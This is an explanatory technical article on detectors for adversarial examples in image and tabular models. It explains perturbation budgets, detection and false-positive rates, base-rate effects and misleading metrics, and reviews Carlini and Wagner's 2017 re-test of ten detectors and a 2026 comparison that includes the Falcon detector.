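# Detecting adversarial examples in image and tabular data: detection rates and false positives

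## What a detector does and how its error rates are read

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the most familiar cases, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that had recognised a cat now labels the image a truck. The idea is older than modern image models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, mentions attacks on spam filters from 2004 and credits two groups with independently showing in 2013 how to build such inputs using a model's gradients. Researchers have since fooled road-sign classifiers with stickers and face recognition with printed eyeglass frames.

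A defender can try to make the model itself harder to fool, usually through adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and trains the model on them with their correct labels. The aim is to raise robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still gets right under the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and it takes a lot of compute.

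A detector examines each input to a model, without changing the model, and flags those that look tampered with before anyone acts on the model's answer. The system can then refuse the flagged inputs or pass them to a person. The detector also flags some unaltered inputs, and published results often make it hard to tell how many.

Some detectors watch sequences of queries instead. An attacker who can only send inputs and read the answers may need tens of thousands of near-identical queries to find one that works, and these detectors look for that pattern. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports catching every attack sequence while wrongly flagging at most 6% of innocent ones. Those rates are per sequence, so they can't be compared with rates per image or per record. All the detectors discussed from here on judge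 one input at a time.

### How large a change the attacker may make

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. An altered version x′ of a natural input x is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. Here D is a way of measuring distance, and ε is a small number called the perturbation budget. The reasoning is that a small enough change cannot alter the right answer, so any change in the model's answer must be a mistake.

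Most papers measure the size of an adversarial change with one of two distances. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. For example, an attacker might change the values of a four-pixel grey image from 120, 130, 200, 60 to 123, 126, 200, 60, on a scale from 0 to 255. The changes are +3, −4, 0 and 0, so the ℓ∞ norm is 4 and the ℓ2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5.

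Papers usually rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 means that no pixel value may change by more than 8 of the 255 steps. The same change can have very different sizes under the two norms. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If the attacker changes every one of them by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 3.0 on the same picture therefore allows a larger total change, and it lets the attacker concentrate that change on a few pixels. Larger changes are usually easier to flag, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without its norm and budget.

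Suppose a model rejects a loan application that lists an income of 41,000, a requested amount of 12,000 and 7 open credit lines. The applicant's real finances stay the same, but they report 6 credit lines and ask for 11,900, and the model approves. In raw units, the ℓ∞ size of this change is 100, which comes entirely from the loan amount. To make the columns comparable, we first divide each change by the column's typical spread. If that spread is 5,000 for the amount and 2 for credit lines, the changes become 0.02 and 0.5, and the credit line determines the ℓ∞ size.

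Records like this are tabular data, and their values must meet constraints that pixels don't have. The number of credit lines must be a whole number, and a total must equal the sum of its parts. Vassilev and colleagues describe two studies of network-security data in which attacks borrowed from images produced records that could not exist. It is also less safe to assume that changing a record leaves the right answer the same. If an applicant actually closes an account and borrows less, the new application is honest, and the lender may be right to approve it.

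### Scores, thresholds and the two rates

A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train a second network, the verifier, beside a frozen classifier. An image's score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the class the classifier chose. If the classifier chooses "ship", for example, the score is 0.03 when the verifier gives "ship" a probability of 0.97, and 0.90 when it gives "ship" a probability of 0.10.

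The detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share it does not flag. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags. The detection rate depends on which adversarial examples are counted. Vashagh and Razavi-Far, for instance, count only altered images that fooled the classifier, which is sensible because a failed attack does not need to be detected.

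Setting the threshold requires no adversarial examples. For an FPR of about 5%, the defender runs the detector on clean inputs it was not trained on and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores. With 1,000 clean inputs, about 50 score above it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set aside 15% of their training images for calibration and compute a separate threshold for each class the classifier can predict, because clean images score higher in some classes than in others. Classes with fewer than 20 calibration images use one shared threshold. On fresh clean images from three datasets, the FPR was between 5.13% and 5.55%, close to the 5% target.

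The defender can know the false positive rate before any attack happens, as long as future clean inputs resemble the calibration batch. A new camera, or a recession that changes who applies for loans, can shift the rate. The defender can't know the detection rate in advance in the same way, because it depends on which adversarial examples the attacker chooses.

Raising the threshold tends to lower both the false positive rate (FPR) and the true positive rate (TPR). Suppose four clean inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four adversarial ones score 0.25, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.4 catches three of the four adversarial inputs and wrongly flags one of the four clean ones. A threshold of 0.65 flags no clean inputs but catches only two adversarial ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold.

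The area under that curve, the AUC, is also the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input. In the toy data, the adversarial example scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.81, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

### Attackers who know about the detector

A static attack goes after the classifier alone. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, write it as a search for the change δ, within the budget, that maximises the loss L(f(x + δ), y). Here f is the classifier, y the true label, and L a number that grows as the answer gets worse. An adaptive attacker also knows the detector g and maximises a sum:

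L(f(x + δ), y) + L(g(x + δ), "adversarial")

The second term grows as the detector becomes surer that the input is clean.

The detector is the same under static and adaptive attacks, and so is its FPR, because the clean inputs haven't changed. The detection rate can differ because it is an average over adversarial examples, and the two attacks produce different ones. A typical perturbation budget allows many altered versions of an image that the classifier gets wrong. A static attack uses only the classifier to find one of them, while an adaptive attack looks for one that also gets a low detector score.

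A detector's detection rate can vary widely even between static attacks. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports that a detector used for comparison caught 50.6% of the examples from one standard attack and 95.3% of those from another. Detection rates fall much further under adaptive attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far directly attacked four simple detectors under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. These detectors score an image by the classifier's confidence or internal activations. At a 5% FPR, they caught between 0% and 2.4% of the adversarial images. On CIFAR-10 their AUCs fell to 3% or less, far below guessing, which means they usually scored altered images as cleaner than real clean ones.

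The verifier held up better, though it caught only 38.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at the same FPR. Most of its robustness came from training on attacks aimed at it. Its AUC under attack was 81.7% with that training and 1.0% in a comparison run without it. When the attacker switched to an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, a kind of change the verifier had not trained on, detection on CIFAR-10 dropped to 2.7%.

Carlini and colleagues argue that only adaptive tests count for much. Their argument comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the whole system except for a small, replaceable secret, because designs leak. They consider passing a static test the bare minimum. Static rates still have some value, because real attackers often use crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had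 marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used optimisation. A static rate may describe fairly well how often a detector catches such attacks, at least until the attackers learn what is stopping them.

An adaptive test is only as good as its attack. If the attack fails because of a bug or a badly chosen step size, the detector looks strong. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a check for this. The tester inverts the goal and uses the attack to look for adversarial examples that the detector flags. An attack that can't find them is probably not taking the detector into account.

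### When attacks are rare

If a service receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are adversarial, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% flags 90 of the adversarial inputs and 49,995 of the 999,900 clean ones. Of the 50,085 alarms, 90 are real, or about 0.18%.

In general, with p as the share of inputs that are adversarial, the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is

TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

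For half of the alarms to be real, false alarms must fall to 90 a day, and that takes an FPR of about 0.009%.

| TPR | FPR | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 38.8% (verifier, CIFAR-10) | 5% | 39 | 49,995 | 0.08% |
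| 21.5% (verifier, CIFAR-10) | 1% | 22 | 9,999 | 0.2% |

The first four rows hold the TPR at 90% while the FPR shrinks, which is optimistic because lowering a real detector's FPR also lowers its TPR. The last two rows use the rates that Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured under adaptive attack, where lowering the FPR from 5% to 1% cut the verifier's detections by almost half.

Thresholds for very low FPRs are also hard to set. At an FPR of 0.009%, about one clean input in 11,000 scores above the threshold. A calibration batch of 7,500 images, or 15% of the CIFAR-10 training set, would contain fewer than one such image on average, so the defender would be guessing where to set the threshold.

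One remedy is to run the detector only where attacks are more common or would do more damage. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this for deepfake calls, with checks reserved for moments such as a large transfer. This could also help in the phishing queue, where 100 of 4,600 pages are adversarial. A detector with the same 90% detection rate and 5% false positive rate would raise 90 real alarms and 225 false ones, so 29% of its alarms would be real. I expect a lower share in practice, since pages that already confuse one model are likely to confuse a detector too.

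*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured false positives in a related field. One detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless agent runs but 38.7% of harmless runs chosen to be difficult. With attacks at 2% of the traffic, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one.

### Summary numbers that hide the false-positive rate

That same detector had an AUC of 0.879. An AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) study a different attack with the same metrics in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, and they point out that more than half of the area comes from FPRs above 50%.

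Two hypothetical detectors, both with an AUC of 0.79, show how much detection rates can differ at the same AUC. The first scores 58% of adversarial examples above every clean input, and its scores for the other 42% are distributed like those of clean inputs. The second gives every adversarial example the same score, which is higher than the scores of 79% of clean inputs. At a 5% FPR, the first catches 60% of adversarial examples and the second catches none. The verifier also had an AUC of 0.79 on CIFAR-10, and its detection rate of 38.8% lies between the two.

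Accuracy on a test set that is half clean and half adversarial equals the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR. The detector in the base-rate example gets 92.5% on such a test, despite raising 49,995 false alarms a day. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, illustrate the problem with an accuracy of 60%, which a detector can reach by catching 20% of adversarial examples with no false alarms, which is useful, or by catching all of them while flagging 80% of clean inputs, which is useless. Balanced accuracy is the same average computed on a test set of any mix, so it has the same problem. Plain accuracy on the real stream is even more misleading, since a detector that never flags anything scores 99.99%.

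The F1 score combines precision with the TPR, as 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the adversarial examples caught, FP the false alarms and FN the misses. How much false alarms lower the score depends on the proportion of adversarial examples in the test set. The base-rate detector has an F1 of 0.92 on a test set that is half adversarial and 0.004 on the daily stream. A detector that flags everything gets 0.667 on the half-adversarial set.

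That last figure helps in reading *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025), which compares image detectors by F1 without giving FPRs. One of them, AEAE, averages 88.9 (out of 100) under static attacks and about 67 under an adaptive one. If the test sets were half adversarial, a detector that flagged every image would score about 67. The paper also picks the threshold that maximises F1 separately for each attack, model and dataset, which a defender who has not yet seen the attack cannot do. A detector can have a relatively high F1 even if it flags many clean images. In *REALIS* (2026), a test of detectors for AI-generated images, the detector with the second-highest F1 on the hardest images wrongly flagged 59% of the real ones.

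Another combined measure, robust accuracy with detection, at least counts every flagged clean input as an error. Carlini and Wagner ask authors to report both the TPR and the FPR, with the TPR at a 1% FPR as a minimum and preferably the whole ROC curve. Even at a 1% FPR, a service that receives a million inputs a day, one in 10,000 of them an attack, would get 9,999 false alarms a day.

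## Ten early detectors re-tested by Carlini and Wagner in 2017

Between August 2016 and April 2017, seven groups of researchers published ways to detect adversarial images, most with encouraging results. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, then tried to fool ten methods from the seven papers, and published the results in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* in November 2017. Six of the methods did much worse than reported even when the attacker didn't know a detector was there, and none withstood an attacker who knew about it.

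Detection had looked promising partly because most of the many proposed methods for making classifiers label adversarial images correctly had failed. Researchers also had a reason to expect adversarial images to differ detectably from natural ones. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assume that natural images fill only a small, thin region of the space of all possible images, called the data manifold. They argue that an attack must push an image off this manifold because it changes the classifier's answer without changing what the picture shows.

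### The ten methods

Three of the ten detectors train a network to recognise adversarial images. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, add an eleventh class for adversarial images to a classifier of handwritten digits and retrain it. The retrained classifier caught at least 99.8% of digits altered by the fast gradient sign attack, which changes every pixel in a single step. It caught 84% of those altered by JSMA, a slower attack that changes only a few pixels, and wrongly flagged about 0.5% of clean digits. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) train a separate network on clean and altered images, without changing the classifier. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attach a small network to the classifier's inner layers. On CIFAR-10, with half the test images altered, this detector's accuracy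 was above 90% for attacks that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 10%.

Another three detectors use principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions, called components, in which a set of images varies, ranks them from most variation to least, and describes each image by its position along each one. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that adversarial images have unusually scattered values on the lowest-ranked components, and uses the variance of those values as the score. The detector's AUC was 100% for fast-gradient images on three datasets, and between 92% and 100% for images altered in many small steps.

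Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, compute PCA values and other simple statistics at each layer of the classifier and train a chain of small classifiers on them. An image leaves the chain as soon as one stage clears it. Li and Li set each stage to keep at least 97% of the adversarial images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the chain caught more than 85% of adversarial images.

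The third PCA method changes the classifier and doesn't flag adversarial inputs. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) drop the low-ranked components and train a classifier on the rest, so that an attacker can't exploit the discarded directions. They report that a successful attack then needs a change up to five times as large.

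Two methods compare distributions. One, also from Grosse and colleagues, tests whether a batch of suspect images and a batch of clean ones come from the same source. It usually needed 50 to 100 images, and it can't tell which image in a batch is the altered one. The other is the density score of Feinman and colleagues, which does judge images singly:

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

φ(x) is the list of values in the classifier's last hidden layer, and the sum runs over the training images xᵢ of the class the classifier chose. The constant σ sets how close two images must be to count as neighbours. An image classified as a truck should lie near many training trucks. The detector flags the image if K is low, which means it has few such neighbours.

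The last two methods disturb the network or the image. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network. Feinman and colleagues leave it on after training, run each image through the network 50 times and measure how much the outputs vary. The outputs for a clean image should mostly agree. A small model combining this score with the density score reached an AUC of 92.6% on digits and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. But in their own tests, when the attack continued well past the point where the classifier failed, the outputs for the altered CIFAR-10 image varied more than those for the original in only 4% of cases.

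The tenth method, from Li and Li, blurs the image by replacing each pixel with the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. This raised the classifier's top-five accuracy on adversarial images from almost 0% to 73%. Li and Li called their own experiment "overly simplistic".

### One attack and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. Their unprotected classifiers were right on 91.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 99.4% of MNIST images. They used their own attack, which searches step by step for the smallest change, in ℓ2 length, that makes the classifier choose the attacker's target class. Several of the original papers had relied on fast gradient sign and JSMA, which are weaker attacks.

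Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers. The first doesn't know that a detector exists, so the attack is static. The second knows the detector completely. The third knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has neither the detector itself nor the exact training data. The third attacker matters only for detectors that stop the first but not the second, because an attacker who succeeds without knowing about the detector needs no more information.

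Carlini and Wagner set no fixed perturbation budget, so the attacker could make whatever change was needed. They recorded the average length of these changes. A detector that can't stop evasion may still be useful by this measure if it forces attackers to make changes large enough for people to see.

### The stronger attack, with the detector unknown to the attacker

Carlini and Wagner trained the detector of Metzen and colleagues and confirmed that it caught 99% of the images from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% at a false-positive rate of 28%. At that rate, the service that receives a million inputs a day would get about 280,000 false alarms daily. They found this detector hard to train and very sensitive to its settings, so its inventors might have got somewhat better results.

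After training on images from the same strong attack, the extra-class method and Gong's separate network detected 98.5% and 98% of the attacks on MNIST, respectively. Neither group had made claims about CIFAR-10, where a 70% detection rate came with a 40% false-positive rate.

Li and Li's chain did worse. Carlini and Wagner say its first stage had originally caught 80% of adversarial images with no false positives. (Li and Li describe a different but also strong result, in which the first layer cleared more than 80% of normal images without passing an adversarial one.) In the re-test, the first stage caught 62% at a 37% false-positive rate on MNIST, and 56% at 40% on CIFAR-10. Flagging 40% of all images at random would catch 40% of the attacks. The whole chain wrongly flagged 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images, probably because stages that separate the two kinds so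 poorly can catch nearly all the adversarial images only by flagging nearly all the clean ones too. Some of the drop may also come from the data, since the re-test didn't repeat the ImageNet experiment, though Carlini and Wagner argue that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack.

The batch test found no significant difference between clean images and 100 adversarial digits. On CIFAR-10 it failed even with all 10,000 test images.

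The density score worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial images got a higher density than the originals they came from, so the detector rated them as more normal. Feinman and colleagues had also tested the score on CIFAR-10 with a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 92.4% of their adversarial images had a lower density than the originals. That version minimises the number of altered pixels, and its changes had an average ℓ2 length of 2.70. The version in the re-test minimises the ℓ2 length itself, and needed only about 0.17 against an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier. This sixteenfold difference probably explains at least part of the disagreement, but the two teams also used different classifiers.

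Dropout was the exception. It had caught 96% of the simple attacks on MNIST with under 1% false positives. Against the strong attack it caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, but Carlini and Wagner give no false-positive rate with these figures. Blurring also did fairly well and undid 80% of the adversarial examples that had only just fooled the classifier.

One of the original papers had already shown how misleading a weak test attack can be. When Grosse and colleagues trained their extra class only on fast-gradient images, it caught 9.6% of the JSMA images. Trained on JSMA images, it caught between 77% and 99.6% of the fast-gradient ones, with the rate rising as the changes grew. Metzen and colleagues also found that detection carried over from stronger attacks to weaker ones, and from smaller changes to larger ones, but not the other way round. A high detection rate against fast gradient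 sign is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch stronger attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced that attack to show that neural networks behave almost linearly, and Carlini and Wagner point out that they never designed it to produce high-quality adversarial examples.

### The black border of MNIST

The PCA score of Hendrycks and Gimpel did detect the strong attack on MNIST, and Carlini and Wagner investigated why. Each MNIST digit sits in the centre of a 28 × 28 pixel frame, so the edge pixels are black (value 0) in almost every image. PCA ranks directions by how much the images vary along them, and the edge pixels barely vary, so the last components consist largely of edge pixels. The last 74 of the 784 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set.

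Nothing in an ordinary attack prevents it from changing the border pixels, and it usually leaves faint grey specks there. The score for MNIST uses the components from about the 700th onward, so in practice the detector was checking whether the border was black.

This probably explains a strange result in the original paper, where every fast-gradient image on MNIST had a score more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. Hendrycks and Gimpel divide each value by the typical spread of its component, so when that spread is almost zero, a barely visible speck produces an enormous value. For the other two datasets, they report a gap of more than ten standard deviations.

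An attacker can fool a digit classifier without changing the border pixels, so this difference lasts only until attackers have a reason to leave the border alone. CIFAR-10 photographs fill the frame, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images on that dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel's near-perfect results on CIFAR-10 came from coarser attacks. A fast-gradient step of 10/255 on every pixel value has an ℓ2 length of about 2.2, roughly thirteen times the length needed to fool the classifier in the re-test.

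The density score may also have benefited from being tested on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner describe it as close to a nearest-neighbour method, which labels an image based on the training images most like it. Earlier work had found that a very similar technique protects against adversarial examples on MNIST.

### Attackers who knew the detector

An attacker with full knowledge fooled both the classifier and the extra-class detector every time, and did the same to Gong's separate network. The cost to the attacker was small, as the average length of the change shows:

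| Detector | Dataset | ℓ2 change, no detector | ℓ2 change, detector evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density score | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout variance | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout variance | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

On MNIST, people begin to notice that something is wrong with the digit when the perturbation reaches a length of about 3.8. On CIFAR-10, the changes remained invisible even when evading the dropout detector required a fivefold increase in length.

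Carlini and Wagner conclude that detectors built from another neural network were the least effective. They find this unsurprising, since an attacker who can fool one network can plausibly fool two. Metzen and colleagues had already attacked their own detector with full knowledge of it, changing each pixel value by at most 1 step out of 255, and its accuracy fell close to chance. They then trained a version against such attacks, and its accuracy stayed above 70%. Carlini and Wagner describe the first version, trained once on a fixed set of adversarial images, so their result doesn't show how well the second would have done.

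Hendrycks and Gimpel had also tried to evade their own detector. They could not produce any adversarial digits with a normal score, and on CIFAR-10 they failed for 92% of the images. They took this as a sign that evasion was difficult, but warned that future attacks might bypass the detector completely. Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial digits that the detector missed. They could have made the same mistake with the dropout detector, because their first informed attack failed and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They worked out why the search had gone badly and changed it, and the next attack succeeded 98% of the time.

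Bhagoji and colleagues' method had a different problem, a weak baseline. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 simple classifiers that kept between 9 and 784 principal components. The one that kept 25 was nearly three times as hard to attack as the one that kept all 784, which fits the original claim reasonably well. But almost any ordinary, undefended convolutional network, the standard type for images, was even harder to attack and more accurate on clean digits. When they put the same PCA step in front of a convolutional network, the gain disappeared. Blurring also gave no gain once the attacker knew about it, because averaging each pixel with its neighbours is a fixed calculation that the attacker can treat as one more layer of the network.

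Keeping the detector secret helped little. Against the extra-class method, an attacker who had trained a copy on different data succeeded 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed to attack an unprotected classifier in the same way. An attacker who had only the 5% of the training data that the defender had not used was also able to evade the density score.

Carlini and Wagner consider dropout the only one of the ten detectors that is not completely broken. The network switches off units at random, so the attacker can't know which ones will be off, and the altered image has to fool the network whichever they are. The detector is therefore almost as hard to attack when the attacker knows about it as when they don't, and Carlini and Wagner call randomisation the most promising direction for future work. The 2018 survey *Adversarial Examples* points out that the detector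 needs a network that uses dropout, which many newer designs have replaced with other techniques.

Carlini and Wagner conclude more broadly that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial images from natural ones. The ten failures show that the traces seven groups had taken for such a property were specific to particular attacks or, in the case of the border, to a particular dataset, though they can't show that no such property exists.

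### Rules for testing a detector

Carlini and Wagner end with five recommendations and remark that most of the papers they examined followed none of them. The first is to test with the strongest attack known. Fast gradient sign and JSMA are acceptable as a first check, but a detector that stops them may not stop any other attack. The second is to build an attack for the specific detector, assuming the attacker knows the detector, and show that the attack fails.

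Reporting both the detection rate and the false-positive rate is the third. Their own dropout figures of 75% and 95% fall short of it.

The fourth recommendation is to test on more than MNIST. On CIFAR-10, some of the detectors that had been tested only on MNIST could not produce an accurate classifier, some missed even fast-gradient images, and others were even easier to evade than the rest of the methods in the re-test. Carlini and Wagner thought CIFAR-10 was a reasonable test for the time being, but expected researchers to need harder data, such as ImageNet, as defences improved.

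Carlini and Wagner's last recommendation is to release the detector's code. They could not get code for seven of the ten methods, even after writing to the authors, and had to rebuild those detectors from the published descriptions before testing them.

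## Eight image detectors compared at a 5% false-positive rate in 2026

In *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise* (2026), Shen, Bi and colleagues tested eight image detectors against the same ten attacks on four datasets and reported a detection rate and a false-positive rate for each combination. One of the eight, Falcon, is their own. They also attacked Falcon with full knowledge of how it works and published its code, so they followed most of Carlini and Wagner's 2017 recommendations for such tests.

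Falcon is designed for third parties protecting a classifier whose network and training data they can't see. For example, a hospital or bank may rent image recognition from a cloud company that returns a label and some confidence scores for each image. Falcon needs only those outputs and a separate set of clean images.

### How Falcon scores an image

Falcon adds noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. Ordinary random noise works badly for this because it covers the whole image and often spoils the parts the classifier needs to recognise a clean image, so Falcon fits the noise to each image.

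One network compresses the image into a shorter description, and a second rebuilds the image from it. The networks, trained only on clean images, keep the main shapes and lose fine detail. The difference between the original and rebuilt images, called the residual, lies mostly along edges and textures. If an attacker has altered the image, the rebuilt version also loses part of the attacker's change, which then appears in the residual.

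Falcon multiplies the residual n by a number σ and adds the result to the image x, giving x + σn. Another small network chooses σ for each image, and its training minimises

1/σ + 0.1 × ‖σn‖

The first term grows when the noise is too weak to disturb an adversarial image, and the second grows when the noise is strong enough to change the labels of clean images. The formula uses only the length of the residual, so in effect the network learns to use a larger σ when the residual is short. This training uses neither adversarial images nor the classifier that Falcon protects.

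Falcon then sends both versions to the classifier, which costs two queries, and compares the two lists of confidence scores, y₁ and y₂:

score = Flag + (1 − cos(y₁, y₂))

Flag is 1 if the top label changes and 0 if it doesn't. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a clean photograph 0.90 for "soccer ball" and 0.10 for "golf ball", then 0.85 and 0.15 after the noise. The label stays the same and the score is about 0.002. An altered photograph gets 0.60 for "golf ball" and 0.40 for "soccer ball", then 0.20 and 0.80 after the noise. The label changes and the score is about 1.26.

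Both parts of the score help. Against C&W, the attack that Carlini and Wagner used in their re-test, the label change alone had an AUC of 0.94 and the cosine part 0.89. Against projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps within a fixed limit on the size of the change to make the classifier's error as large as possible, the cosine part had an AUC of 1.00 and the label change 0.85. The label change probably did worse here because PGD often makes the classifier so confident in the wrong label that the noise lowers its confidence without changing the label. The combined score had an AUC of 0.96 against C&W and 0.99 against PGD.

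### Why distance from the decision boundary matters

The decision boundary is the surface in the space of all images where the classifier's answer changes. An attack designed to make the smallest possible change need not move an image far beyond that surface, so a little extra noise can push the altered image back across it. Most clean images lie further from it. In one pair of photographs, the altered image lost its false label with noise at σ = 0.1, while the clean one kept its label up to σ = 2.4. Any σ between these values separates the two images, and Shen and colleagues call the width of this range the tolerance gap.

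For noise in a fixed direction n, they write the largest σ that an image can tolerate as

σ_max = ‖d‖² / (n · d)

where d is the shortest step from the image to the boundary. An image tolerates less noise when it is close to the boundary, and also when the noise points towards it. They prove that the gap is positive when the adversarial image is closer to the boundary than its original and the noise also pushes it harder in that direction. With AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong attacks, the adversarial image was closer in 96% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 95% on ImageNet. They estimated these distances by searching along 1,000 random directions. Such a search is unlikely to find the shortest route, so the percentages are really about tolerance to random noise.

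The proof assumes that the noise affects adversarial images more than clean ones, and the evidence for this is experimental. On 3,000 images and under four attacks, the gap was always positive with Falcon's noise but not always with ordinary random noise. Even with a positive gap, Falcon must use one σ for an image without knowing whether the image is adversarial. On ImageNet, a fixed σ of 1.0 caught 83.3% of AutoAttack images, compared with 93.8% for σ values chosen image by image. Replacing the residual with random noise cut the rate to 47.8%.

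The argument also fails for attacks that make large, visible changes. An adversarial patch is a printed sticker or image region that fools the classifier wherever it appears. Shen and colleagues pasted patches into ImageNet photographs, covering 6%, 8% and 10% of the image, and found that the gap was no longer always positive. They say this happens because the patches push images far beyond the boundary.

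### The seven other detectors

Four of the competing detectors need more than the classifier's outputs. BEYOND, from *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2022), makes cropped and noisy copies of the image and uses a separate network to check whether the image resembles them. A2D, introduced in *Attack as Defense* (2021), attacks the input again and measures how much effort the attack takes. The attack should succeed quickly on an adversarial image near the decision boundary, but measuring this requires full access to the classifier.

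CNet, called ContraNet in *MixDefense* (2021), generates an image from the classifier's label and compares it with the input. If the classifier labels a cat "truck", the generated image shows a truck, and the mismatch reveals the attack. The smaller the attacker's change, the clearer the mismatch, because the input still looks like a cat. MIAED trains a second classifier and flags any image that the two classifiers label differently.

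The remaining three alter the image and compare the classifier's outputs, as Falcon does. Feature squeezing simplifies the image, for instance by reducing its colour depth or smoothing it, and flags the image if the confidence scores change too much. MagNet uses a trained network to produce the altered version. Randomised smoothing was originally a way to classify an image by a vote over many noisy copies. Shen and colleagues turned it into a detector that flags an image when the vote differs from the classifier's original label. This detector needs about 1,000 queries per image.

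### Detection rates on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The next table gives detection rates under static attacks, with all figures in percent. ImageNet-1000 is the version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories, and the AutoAttack budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Detector | ImageNet-1000: FPR | AutoAttack | C&W | CIFAR-10: FPR | AutoAttack | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 5.0 | 93.8 | 94.0 | 5.0 | 85.3 | 91.2 |
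| BEYOND | 5.0 | 68.8 | 79.1 | 5.0 | 74.4 | 88.7 |
| CNet | 5.0 | 69.6 | 86.4 | 5.0 | 72.2 | 88.8 |
| A2D | 5.0 | 66.9 | 71.9 | 5.0 | 69.4 | 73.1 |
| MIAED | 10.6 | 66.5 | 73.1 | 7.8 | 69.2 | 81.5 |
| MagNet | 5.0 | 57.3 | 58.6 | 5.0 | 42.9 | 83.8 |
| Feature squeezing | 5.0 | 55.5 | 65.4 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Randomised smoothing | 10.0 | 52.2 | 62.6 | 12.2 | 67.3 | 81.9 |

MIAED and randomised smoothing give a yes or no without an adjustable threshold, so Shen and colleagues couldn't set them to a 5% false-positive rate. Falcon has a higher detection rate and a lower false-positive rate than either, but some of the other comparisons are inconclusive. On CIFAR-10, for example, randomised smoothing caught more C&W images than A2D (81.9% against 73.1%) but also flagged more than twice as many clean ones. Randomised smoothing uses 1,000 noisy copies, so the share of copies that disagree could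 have served as an adjustable score.

Falcon's lead is largest on ImageNet-1000, where it missed about 6% of AutoAttack images and the next best detector missed about 30%. On CIFAR-10, Falcon led BEYOND and CNet by only about 2.5 percentage points against C&W. Feature squeezing caught 4.7% of AutoAttack images on CIFAR-10, about the same as flagging 5% of images at random.

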